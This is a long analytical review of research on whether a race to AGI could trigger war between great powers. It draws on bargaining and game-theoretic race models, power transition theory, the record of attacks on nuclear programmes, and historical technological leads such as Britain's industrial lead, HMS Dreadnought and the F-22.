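Preventive war is only one way AI could lead to conflict. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues examine six in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, though they think such a war is unlikely. One that RAND highlights in its summary is opportunism, where a state that has gained military or economic advantages from AI decides that aggression is now worthwhile. In this case, the stronger state starts the war after the shift in power. Fear of such an attack makes preventive war tempting to the weaker state before the shift.

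### Whether uncertainty or speed is the greater danger

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether faster progress towards AGI would reduce or increase these dangers.

Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives. In this "pre-AGI zone", governments are deeply uncertain about their rivals' capabilities and intentions, so they may miscalculate. Kreps accepts that they have ways of managing this risk. A faster and more transparent race could shorten the period and give governments consistent expectations. Once AGI existed, it might help them predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

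Brundage sees the pace of competition as the crisis itself, because fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Brundage already sees this in the commercial sector and expects the consequences to get worse as systems become more capable. In 2025, Brundage forecast that by 2027 AI could do most economically valuable tasks done on a computer, and would make cyberwarfare and the development of biological weapons much easier. Brundage also warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

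Kreps is mostly describing Fearon's private-information problem, and clarity is a good remedy for that. But clarity does not solve a commitment problem and can make one worse. In the worked example, a government that puts the probability of the shift at 10% will wait, but will fight if it learns that the shift is certain. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it grew less uncertain. Speed can also make a commitment problem worse, since a decline that takes eight periods can be peaceful when the same decline in one period leads to war.

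Kreps's argument therefore depends on what governments would learn from greater clarity. A clearer view would reassure them if AGI's advantages turned out to be modest, or if AGI could not overcome nuclear deterrence, as Fearon argues in the same volume. But if AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, a fast and transparent race would create the conditions for war in Powell's model.

It is also unclear whether a race can be both fast and transparent. The volume's editors suggest that the dispute may depend on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. It probably does, because racing companies and governments have strong reasons to hide their best systems. Brundage's worry about accidents applies regardless of how transparent the rivals are.

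### When racing is the rational choice

Even if both governments agreed with Brundage, they might still race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show why in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a model based on the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950.

Two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or at a faster one, with less effort spent on reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both bear a shared harm *c*, which represents loss of control over AI, its misuse to make weapons of mass destruction, and conflict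 between great powers.

By accelerating while its rival holds back, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expected rewards and loses *c*. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so that the gain is 2. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows:

| What the two countries do | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| This country alone accelerates | 7 | 5 | 1 |
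| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 | −3 |

When the shared cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Neither country has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because each would gain by breaking its own.

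When the shared cost is 3, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration is stable too. Once the rival has accelerated, the danger exists anyway, and holding back only makes a country more likely to come second. In this coordination game, each country wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will, so Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge of the risks and ways of verifying what the other side is doing.

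The last column of the table shows the worst case, in which both countries expect a net loss if they race, but neither can improve its position by stopping alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region", where countries race because leading is so much better than following, even though the leader also expects to lose. The paper is pessimistic about voluntary pauses because they don't change the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, a large enough shared risk at least makes restraint stable once both countries have chosen it.

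Some of this depends on the questionable assumption, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, that one country racing is as dangerous as two. If the shared cost were 3 with one country racing and more than 5 with two, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival accelerated, and the race would stop. Two careless AGI projects are probably more dangerous than one, although it is hard to say by how much. The model also assumes that both governments assess the risks and benefits identically, which no two governments do.

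In another version of the model, the countries each choose a pace and keep to it every round until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If the shared cost and the net gain from accelerating alone are both 1, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it earns at least about 0.11 more per round than accelerating does. If the chance is 80%, restraint has to earn at least 4 more. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI still seems far off, which is also when governments feel the least urgency about it.

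In this model, neither country can attack the other's project. Root models the possibility of such attacks and gets a bleaker result. In Root's simplest game, the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it. Adding "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding cumulative dangers to both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

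### The triple risk

Abraham and colleagues combine war and loss of control into a single shared cost. In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues separate them and argue that an AI race carries three risks: being overtaken by the rival, triggering a war, and losing control of AI. American politicians talk mostly about being overtaken. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But racing harder to avoid being overtaken increases the other two risks, and the country that races may lose anyway.

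Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A government might also enter a confrontation unaware that its rival's hackers had compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win, which is Fearon's private-information problem. A race might also encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automation might appeal most to a weaker state that was losing ground. Such a state would already have a motive for preventive war, and automation would leave less time for anyone to change their mind.

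Losing control of AGI would hurt the winner too, and the winner would still face other dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that solving alignment would remove only one of several independent catastrophic risks. Misuse and preventive war would remain. If this is right, a breakthrough in alignment would reduce the danger that racing poses to all sides without eliminating it.

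A leader that might lose control of its AI could not guarantee its rival's safety, and no share of the prize would compensate the rival for that danger. The rival would therefore have a reason to attack even if the leader were completely trustworthy. But the leader would face the same danger, so it would have a selfish reason to keep a promise to slow down, unlike the rising state in the worked example.

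## How often shifts in power have led to war

Political scientists have used lists of past conflicts to study how often shifts in power have led to war, since a model can only show how a shift might cause one. Some study rising states that caught up with the leading state of their day, and others study attacks by states that expected to become weaker. Their results differ on when the danger is greatest and who is most likely to attack.

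### Power transition theory and *The War Ledger*

*The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1980) argued that war is most likely when a dissatisfied great power draws level with the most powerful state. Many statesmen and scholars have believed instead that an even balance of power keeps the peace, because no state can be confident of winning. According to Organski and Kugler's power transition theory, which Organski first proposed in 1958, the most powerful state leads an international order that benefits that state and its friends. Some great powers become strong only after others have divided up the benefits, and they want a larger share. War is less likely if the challenger is much weaker than the leader, because it would expect to lose, or if it is satisfied, because it has little to fight for.

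Organski and Kugler think states gain power mainly by developing at home, through economic productivity and a government that can collect and use the country's resources. Balance-of-power theorists put more weight on alliances. AGI fits Organski and Kugler's account better, because alliances alone could not match it.

Organski and Kugler's *The War Ledger* (1980) tests power transition theory by comparing the strongest states from 1860 onwards, using total economic output as the measure of power. It examines the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the two world wars. It finds that these states fought each other only when one was overtaking another, and that only about half of the overtakings led to war. It therefore treats an overtaking as necessary but not sufficient for a major war.

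Four wars is a small sample, and critics dispute all of them. The political scientist Steve Chan attacked the theory in a 2020 book, which DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) debated in *Roundtable XII-2*. One reviewer, Jack Levy, agrees with Chan that the Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars do not belong in the test, because none of the four countries was trying to challenge Britain or the global order. Levy also thinks the theory misreads the world wars as a struggle between Britain and Germany for global supremacy, when Germany mainly wanted to dominate continental Europe. In 1914 Germany was most afraid of Russia's growing power, and its naval race with Britain had been more or less over since 1912.

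Supporters of power transition theory disagree about when war should break out. Organski originally expected the challenger to attack shortly before it overtook the leader, but in *The War Ledger* the challenger attacked afterwards. A 2000 book by Ronald Tammen and colleagues reported newer research in which the risk of war rose before the overtaking and fell after it. Levy points out that a challenger who attacks early will probably lose and would do better to wait. The leader, by contrast, has the preventive motive to attack early that bargaining models describe.

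### Later tests of the theory

The leading state changes so rarely that researchers have had to look elsewhere for cases, including pairs of states within a single region. Patrick Rhamey, another contributor to the roundtable, defends the theory as a claim about probabilities, in which war is more likely when two states are about equally powerful, more likely when one is dissatisfied, and most likely when both are true. He cites a 2011 study by Braithwaite and Lemke as confirmation that parity raises the risk. He also cites a 2003 study by Lemke, in which leading states were less likely to strike first than challengers that had already overtaken them.

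Dissatisfaction is harder to test. Researchers have tried to infer it from how similar two states' alliances are, or from how much a state pays to borrow money, but they have not agreed on a measure, and Levy reports that most tests leave it out. This is a serious gap, because the theory relies on dissatisfaction to explain why some shifts in power are peaceful. The American economy overtook Britain's between 1875 and 1880 without a war, which power transition theorists attribute to the United States being content with the British-led order. They may be right, but without an independent measure it is too easy to call a state satisfied because it did not fight.

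Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, criticise power transition theory much more harshly. They find that transitions are very rare, have mostly been peaceful, and seldom come from differences in economic growth. They also think transitions are more often the result of wars than the cause. A state may become the leader because a war has ruined its competitors. The war and the transition then occur close together, but the theory has cause and effect backwards.

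Across large numbers of ordinary pairs of states, war is probably more likely when the two are about equal in power, if only because a very weak state usually gives in without fighting. This pattern is much less certain for the world's one or two most powerful states.

### Allison's 12 wars in 16 cases

The best-known statistic about rising powers comes from Graham Allison of Harvard University. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Allison calls this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta.

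Allison's team started from general histories and noted every case in which historians described a contest between a major rising power and a ruling one. When historians disagreed, the team used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle the question. The team counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* page argues that the usual worries about selection bias do not apply, because the team tried to include every case rather than a sample.

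That defence works only if there is a clear rule for what counts as a case. The Belfer Center admits that there is no agreed measure of national power, and a group at New York University that re-examined the project objects that it never formally defines "rising" or "ruling" power. Some of the resulting classifications are odd. The Hapsburgs count as the rising power in their wars with France and the ruling power in their wars with the Ottomans, though both series of wars began in the 1520s. England counts as a rising power against the Dutch Republic, although the Dutch stayed dominant through several wars. The cases also differ in what was at stake, such as global trade or control of northern Europe.

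The coding also makes war easy to find. The Ottoman case covers three separate conflicts between 1526 and 1699, a period so long that two neighbouring empires would probably have fought under any distribution of power. Early modern great powers fought each other often anyway, and the file has no comparison group of great powers that were not overtaking each other, so it cannot show that transitions made war more likely. Levy adds that Allison, too, wrongly treats the First World War as mainly an Anglo-German struggle. Hanania argues in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison leaves out other causes of war.

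Even if all 16 cases were sound and independent, the chance of war in the next one would be very uncertain, since the usual 95% confidence interval for 12 wars in 16 cases runs from about 48% to 93%. The average also obscures a change over time. Both cases after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of a reunited Germany in Europe, ended without a war between the rivals.

In *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, Chan rejects both Allison's reasoning and power transition theory as guides to relations between the United States and China. In the book that the roundtable reviewed, Chan also worries that talk of dangerous transitions could be self-fulfilling if it persuades leaders to treat a rival as an enemy.

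### Wars over an expected decline

An AGI monopoly might frighten a government years before any state overtook another in power. Ordinary data on power are of little use for studying that fear because they measure the strength states had at the time, rather than the strength leaders expected them to have later.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to predict states' future power, used its predictions to stand in for leaders' expectations, and compared them with the wars that states started. The better a state's predicted chance of winning a future war against another state, the more likely the other state was to attack it. This directly supports the idea that states fight to avoid a worse position later, although leaders may not have expected what the model predicted.

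*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classifies 29% of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997, or about 23 wars, as pre-emptive or preventive. That figure includes wars a state started because it thought an attack was imminent, so wars begun only out of fear of long-term decline are probably rarer.

Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, concluded that a feared shift in power is most dangerous when the declining state is still far stronger than its rival, which is nearly the opposite of what power transition theory holds. Such a state would lose little in a war and can be fairly sure of winning, so even a modest expected shift may persuade it to attack. War between equals is destructive and its outcome uncertain, so only a large expected shift makes it worthwhile.

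In an earlier version of the study, Schub examined 113 episodes in which a state faced a rival with a nuclear programme and 16 in which the balance between major powers was shifting. He measured power by military spending. The baseline probability of preventive conflict was 16%. The probability was on average 21 percentage points higher for a pair as lopsided as the United States and Iraq than for one as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq.

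These results are compatible with power transition theory, since Organski and Kugler mostly explained attacks by challengers, while Schub explained attacks by declining states. They also fit Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a state is more likely to attack to keep an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. Schub found the results encouraging for the United States and China, which are much closer to equal than the United States and Iraq were. They are less encouraging about AGI, because many people expect it to cause the large shift in power that Schub thinks would be necessary for war.

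### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical parallel to a technology that might suddenly change the balance of power, and governments have sometimes used force to stop others from getting them. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (c. 2012), Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The table lists the main attacks in Fuhrmann's account, along with one on Israel, which already had the bomb.

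| Target | Attacker | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | Second World War |
| Osiraq reactor, Iraq | Iran, 1980 | Iran–Iraq War |
| Osiraq reactor, Iraq | Israel, 1981 | Surprise raid |
| Bushehr power plant, Iran | Iraq, from 1984 | Iran–Iraq War |
| Many nuclear sites in Iraq | United States, 1991 | Gulf War |
| Dimona, Israel | Iraq, 1991 | Gulf War; the missiles missed |
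| Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | United States, 1993 | Punishment for obstructing inspections |
| Machine-tool plant, Iraq | United States and Britain, 1998 | Campaign against Iraqi weapons programmes |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Israel, 2007 | Surprise raid |

Many of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons, and Iraq was the target in five of the nine rows. Only the two Israeli raids came without warning. The 1981 raid killed 11 people and did not start a war. Such attacks still happen, as when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

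Governments have also planned attacks that they did not carry out. In the early 1960s American officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear facilities, or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States, without success, to help it attack a South African nuclear facility.

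In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examined every case they found between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. A history of violent conflict between the two states made this more likely (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006), and a later team reran the analysis and got the same figures. The standard error is large, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Fuhrmann also stresses the target's form of government. Every target without nuclear weapons that was attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies had considered building a bomb or built one.

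More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no good evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters states. Fuhrmann's own history contains apparent exceptions. The United States decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and India worried that the world would condemn a raid on Kahuta. This may be partly because the dataset includes attacks that governments only considered, so a government that drew up a plan and then abandoned it out of fear can still count as a case.

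The chance of success also affects whether states attack. Iraq and Syria each had one facility whose loss would have crippled the nuclear programme, whereas Iran had at least half a dozen important sites. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that dispersed data centres would make an attack over AGI less likely.

### Why hidden programmes invite attack

In Debs and Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, preventive war depends on secrecy. They model a state that can invest in a weapon that would cause a large, rapid shift in power. If its rivals can see the investment, the state knows they would attack, so it does not invest and peace always survives. If it can hide the investment, it may try to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Its rivals know this and may attack on suspicion alone.

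The more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit a state that has no weapons programme. The threat of attack deters most states from starting one, but rivals who cannot verify this may attack them anyway. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this pattern, since the United States went to war over weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned.

AGI would be easy to hide in some respects, since satellites can see a large data centre but not what it is training. The model's claim that openness keeps the peace applies less well to AGI. American companies are building enormous computing clusters in full view, and fear of a Chinese attack has not stopped them. Either they think China does not expect a decisive shift in power, or they think American nuclear weapons rule out an attack. If both assumptions are wrong, openness will not prevent a war.

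### How far the record applies to AGI

The usual measures of power would barely register AGI. The composite index that many of these researchers use counts population, industry and arms, none of which would change on the day a laboratory finished training the first AGI system. The usual measures are also unreliable for dating slow transitions, so they would not be much help in dating a fast one. China overtook the United States on the composite index in the late 1990s, while some power transition theorists who used output adjusted for local prices expected China to overtake by 2020. Few observers think China is the stronger power even now.

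Most of the transitions in these studies were also much slower than an intelligence explosion would be. They took decades, and *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts between states as exceedingly rare. Even a perfect study of past economic transitions would therefore include almost nothing comparable. Levy's work on preventive war finds that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke preventive action when they take a rival across a threshold, such as getting nuclear weapons. AGI might be another such threshold, although a blurry one, which makes the nuclear cases more useful than the economic ones.

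But the nuclear cases mostly involve attacks on states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but decided against it. One such decision is too little evidence to estimate what the United States or China would do about the other's data centres.

Power transition theory associates war with parity, so its prediction depends on who gets AGI first. If the United States did, it would pull further ahead of China, and the theory implies that the danger would fall. If China did, it would have to reach parity before gaining a commanding lead. It might do so in months instead of decades, which would leave less time for a war to start but also less time for either government to adjust. Schub's results add a risk in the American case, because a leader that is still ahead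 has the strongest reason to attack.

The best statistical evidence on the danger a state faces as it approaches a leap in power comes from researchers writing for the Rising Powers Initiative, a programme at George Washington University. They found that the closer a state gets to nuclear weapons, the greater the risk that another state will attack it, especially over territory. Once it has the weapons, the risk falls sharply, though not below the risk for states that never sought them. An AGI monopoly might follow the same path, but while a few working bombs can deter attack, a newly trained AGI would not protect its owner until it had been used to build something that could. The dangerous period could therefore continue for months or years after AGI arrived, while rivals could still do serious damage.

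A completed leap in power would be safer only if the leading state were content with what it had. Power transition theorists assume the leader is content because it built the existing order to suit itself. Chan disputes this even for the United States, arguing that it has often tried to change the order it leads. A government with an AGI monopoly might decide that the existing order gave it far too little for its new strength, and no weaker state would be close enough to parity to deter it.

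## Industrial and military leads before 1945: how large they were and why they ended

What a state could do with an AGI monopoly would depend on how far ahead it got and how soon others caught up. Several countries had large technological leads before 1945. Britain industrialised first, European armies used machine guns against opponents who had few or none, and in 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every other warship. Some of these leads lasted for generations and others only a few years.

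### Britain's industrial lead

Britain made about 2% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and almost 23% in 1880. The table gives estimates from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, as percentages of world manufacturing output.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
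| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Even at its peak, Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactures. Its lead per person was much larger. In 1860, Britain scored 64 on an index of industrialisation per head in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, compared with 21 for the United States, 15 for Germany and 4 for China.

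The United States passed Britain in total output before 1900 and in output per head by 1913. Germany caught up less fully, and its output per head was still about a quarter below Britain's in 1913. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* puts Britain's share at 31.8% in 1870 and 14.0% in 1913, when Germany had 15.7%. These estimates start from a higher British figure than the table above, so the two sets don't join up. Historians have nevertheless often described Germany as leapfrogging Britain, and Broadberry (2007) notes that Alexander Gerschenkron and David Landes bolstered this view by stressing German heavy industry.

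British industry kept growing throughout, but it lost first place because other countries learned its techniques and some of them had more people and materials. American Affairs points out that the latecomers often used domestic resources that Britain did not have. Britain had tried to keep its techniques at home, banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. People evaded these controls from the start. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 having memorised the design of the machines, and soon had a mill running in Rhode Island.

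### Steamers in the First Opium War

When Britain went to war with China in 1839, China probably still made more goods in total than Britain. The war began after Chinese officials destroyed opium that British merchants had smuggled into Canton, and Britain won easily.

Armed steamers were one reason Britain defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–42). The East India Company's iron-hulled *Nemesis* needed only about six feet of water, so it could enter rivers too shallow for large warships. It could also move against the wind and current, and tow sailing ships. In January 1841 it helped capture the forts guarding the approach to Canton. In the summer of 1842 steamers towed the British fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, crosses the river. With the canal cut and Nanjing under threat, the Chinese court made peace. It ceded Hong Kong,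 opened five ports to trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

Britain gained the power to dictate terms to China, which is far short of what Bostrom means by a decisive strategic advantage. It could not have governed China and did not try. It won by using a modest number of ships where China was especially vulnerable. A state with AGI might look for similar weak points, such as a power grid or a payments system, long before it could defeat a rival's whole army.

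China acquired modern ships within a couple of generations. By 1890, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* (2026), it had armoured battleships, protected cruisers and torpedo boats, as well as its own shipyards and naval academies. Japan destroyed or captured the best of these ships in 1894–95. China's northern fleet was short of good shells and fought almost alone, because the other regional fleets mostly stayed out of the war.

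### Machine guns at Omdurman and on the Somme

On 2 September 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 25,000 under Herbert Kitchener fought about 50,000 followers of the Khalifa Abdallahi. Kitchener had magazine rifles, Maxim machine guns, artillery and gunboats on the Nile. A new railway across the desert supplied his army. It killed more than 10,000 of the Khalifa's men and lost about 48 dead. The Khalifa's army had rifles too, but many were old, and it attacked in daylight across open ground, which gave the Maxims a clear field of fire.

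No European army gained anything like this advantage over another, since all of them could buy or make the same gun. The standard British and German heavy machine guns of the First World War were both based on Maxim's design. Armies on both sides also learned to dig in, spread out and rely on artillery. Machine guns now favoured whichever side was defending. On the first day of the Somme, in July 1916, more than 19,000 British soldiers died attacking German lines.

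Armies outside Europe could also close the gap by buying weapons. At Adwa in 1896, an Ethiopian army with imported rifles and artillery decisively defeated an Italian one.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the 1991 Gulf War assumes a military gap more like the one at Omdurman. If the leading state had AGI and its rival's AI were about a year behind, the gap might be that wide, or it might be narrow enough for a war between them to look more like the Somme. The width of the gap would depend on how much military use each state had made of its AI, which neither could be sure of beforehand.

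### How much early conquest owed to technology

In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded overseas by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful Asian and African states. On his account, better weapons do not explain this earlier expansion, although Omdurman might suggest that they do. He rejects the theory that constant war within Europe produced gunpowder weapons, new tactics and strong states, which Europeans then used to conquer other continents. He objects that the expeditions Europeans sent overseas lacked the features of this "military revolution".

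His book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) adds disease as an explanation for conquest in the Americas. Francisco Pizarro had guns when he attacked the Inca empire, but his army numbered only 170, as the New York Journal of Books notes in its review. Smallpox had already reached the empire, a civil war had divided it, and many of its subject peoples joined the Spanish.

StrategyPage objects that Sharman does not properly explain British success in India, where Britain built a large territorial empire in the eighteenth century, before it had steamships or Maxim guns. This is a real problem for his argument, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian and were paid from Indian taxes, which fits his emphasis on local support. However, those soldiers fought with European drill and weapons. The Company relied on both technology and local allies,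 and it is hard to say how far it would have got with only one of them.

If Sharman is right, people who expect AGI to bring world domination may be overrating technology's role in earlier empires. His argument also suggests that a state with AGI might extend its control without much fighting, by backing one faction in a divided country or offering a government help against its neighbours. A united country with a functioning state would be much harder to control this way.

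### HMS *Dreadnought*

The battleship *Dreadnought* had the firepower of two or three older battleships, better protection, and turbine engines that made it faster. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, write that it made every existing battleship obsolete. Britain had the most to lose because it had the most battleships. Its policy since 1889 had been to keep a fleet at least as strong as the next two navies combined, but it led by only one ship in the new type.

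If Britain had held back from building a battleship armed entirely with big guns, it would not have kept its old advantage for long. Japan and the United States had thought of the design first, as Robert Farley observed in an exchange that continues in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Britain would probably have had to catch up with one of them.

Germany was badly placed to respond. It had been building modern warships for little more than a decade. Its yards had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept developing older designs until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, had obstructed research on turbines and opposed more capable battleships, fearing that their cost would break up the political coalition that supported his fleet.

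Germany still copied the *Dreadnought* in three to five years, and in some respects it did better than Britain. Krupp's six-inch armour was about as effective as eight-inch plate from the Harvey company. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit their targets. Britain kept its naval lead by building more ships, and had 28 dreadnought battleships at Jutland to Germany's 16.

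An AGI monopoly could similarly devalue its holder's older advantages. The United States has spent decades and enormous sums on aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft. If AGI made it possible to design cheap weapons that defeat them, a rival that got AGI two years later would have far less invested in obsolete weapons, and could start building the new ones from a more equal position than it has today.

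### Why weapons have become harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli use the *Dreadnought* mainly as a contrast with the present. Their other case is the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China had advantages in copying it that imperial Germany lacked, including foreign investment, joint research with Western companies and cyber espionage on a huge scale. Yet about twenty years after China started work on its own stealth fighter, the aircraft was still inferior to the F-22.

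"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" argues that advanced weapons have become harder to copy because they are more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and the number of ways components can interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of components. Engineers solve such problems through years of testing, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and cannot fully write down. This knowledge is also spread across organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy or defector could take only a fraction of what they knew.

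The United States has even had trouble reproducing its own technology. When it needed more of a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, it could not make it, because it had kept few records of how it made the original in the 1980s and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Farley agrees with much of Gilli and Gilli's argument but questions their comparison of the *Dreadnought* with stealth aircraft. He argues that the *Dreadnought* was bound to be easier to copy because it mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required frontier research. Gilli and Gilli reply that shipbuilding was the aerospace industry of its day, that turbines and fire control were still new, and that the F-22 also improved on earlier stealth aircraft. Their answer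 is reasonable, but two cases are very few for a claim about 150 years of military technology.

Farley's other complaint, that they say little about the arms trade, is harder to answer. Countries often buy technology they cannot copy. Brazil could not have built a dreadnought, but a British yard supplied it with one in 1910, before France or Russia had any. The Soviet Union learned through spies how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviets then bought suitable machines from Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls.

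Gilli and Gilli's evidence on China ends in 2018. China has since put its J-20 stealth fighter into large-scale production with Chinese engines. The difficulties Gilli and Gilli describe delayed China by many years, and a delay that long might matter a great deal in a contest over AGI.

### Whether inventing or spreading a technology matters more

Leaders who want to reach AGI first often assume that national power comes from inventing the era's most important technology. A similar theory in political science holds that a country rises by dominating a few new industries and taking the profits before others can enter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* cites Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

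Jeffrey Ding rejects this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which have uses throughout the economy. These take decades to raise productivity, because firms have to reorganise and train people to use them. The country that spreads them most widely therefore gains the most, and this depends more on having many ordinary engineers and technicians than on having the best scientists.

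Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. In the first, from the late eighteenth century, Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery across many industries than to the usual explanation for Britain's rise, its dominance of cotton textiles. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install machines and keep them running.

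The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is Ding's strongest case. The United States overtook Britain without leading in science. Germany led the world in chemicals, and its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, so Germany should have been the country to overtake Britain if leadership in new industries decided the matter. American manufacturers used machine tools to make interchangeable parts, and carried the method from sewing machines to bicycles to cars. American colleges also trained many more mechanical engineers.

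In the late twentieth century Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because the United States spread computers more widely through its economy and trained many more people in software than Japan did.

These cases are good evidence that being first in a new industry is not enough. They are weaker evidence that diffusion was the cause, because in the second and third cases the United States was also much larger than its rivals and had abundant land, coal and oil. Size can explain why America's total output overtook Britain's, but not why its output per head did.

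If Ding's theory holds for AGI, a country that got it second could still end up more powerful by putting it to better use. But AGI might remove the bottleneck the theory depends on. A firm that lacked engineers could have AGI do their work, including installing more AGI, so the first country to have it could also be the first to spread it.

### How long technologies took to spread

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries after their invention. The average was 45 years. They inferred the dates from the pattern of use, which in their model climbs steeply when a technology is new to a country and flattens later. In an earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), the estimated adoption dates for steam and motor ships are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They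 set aside nearly a third of their estimates as implausible.

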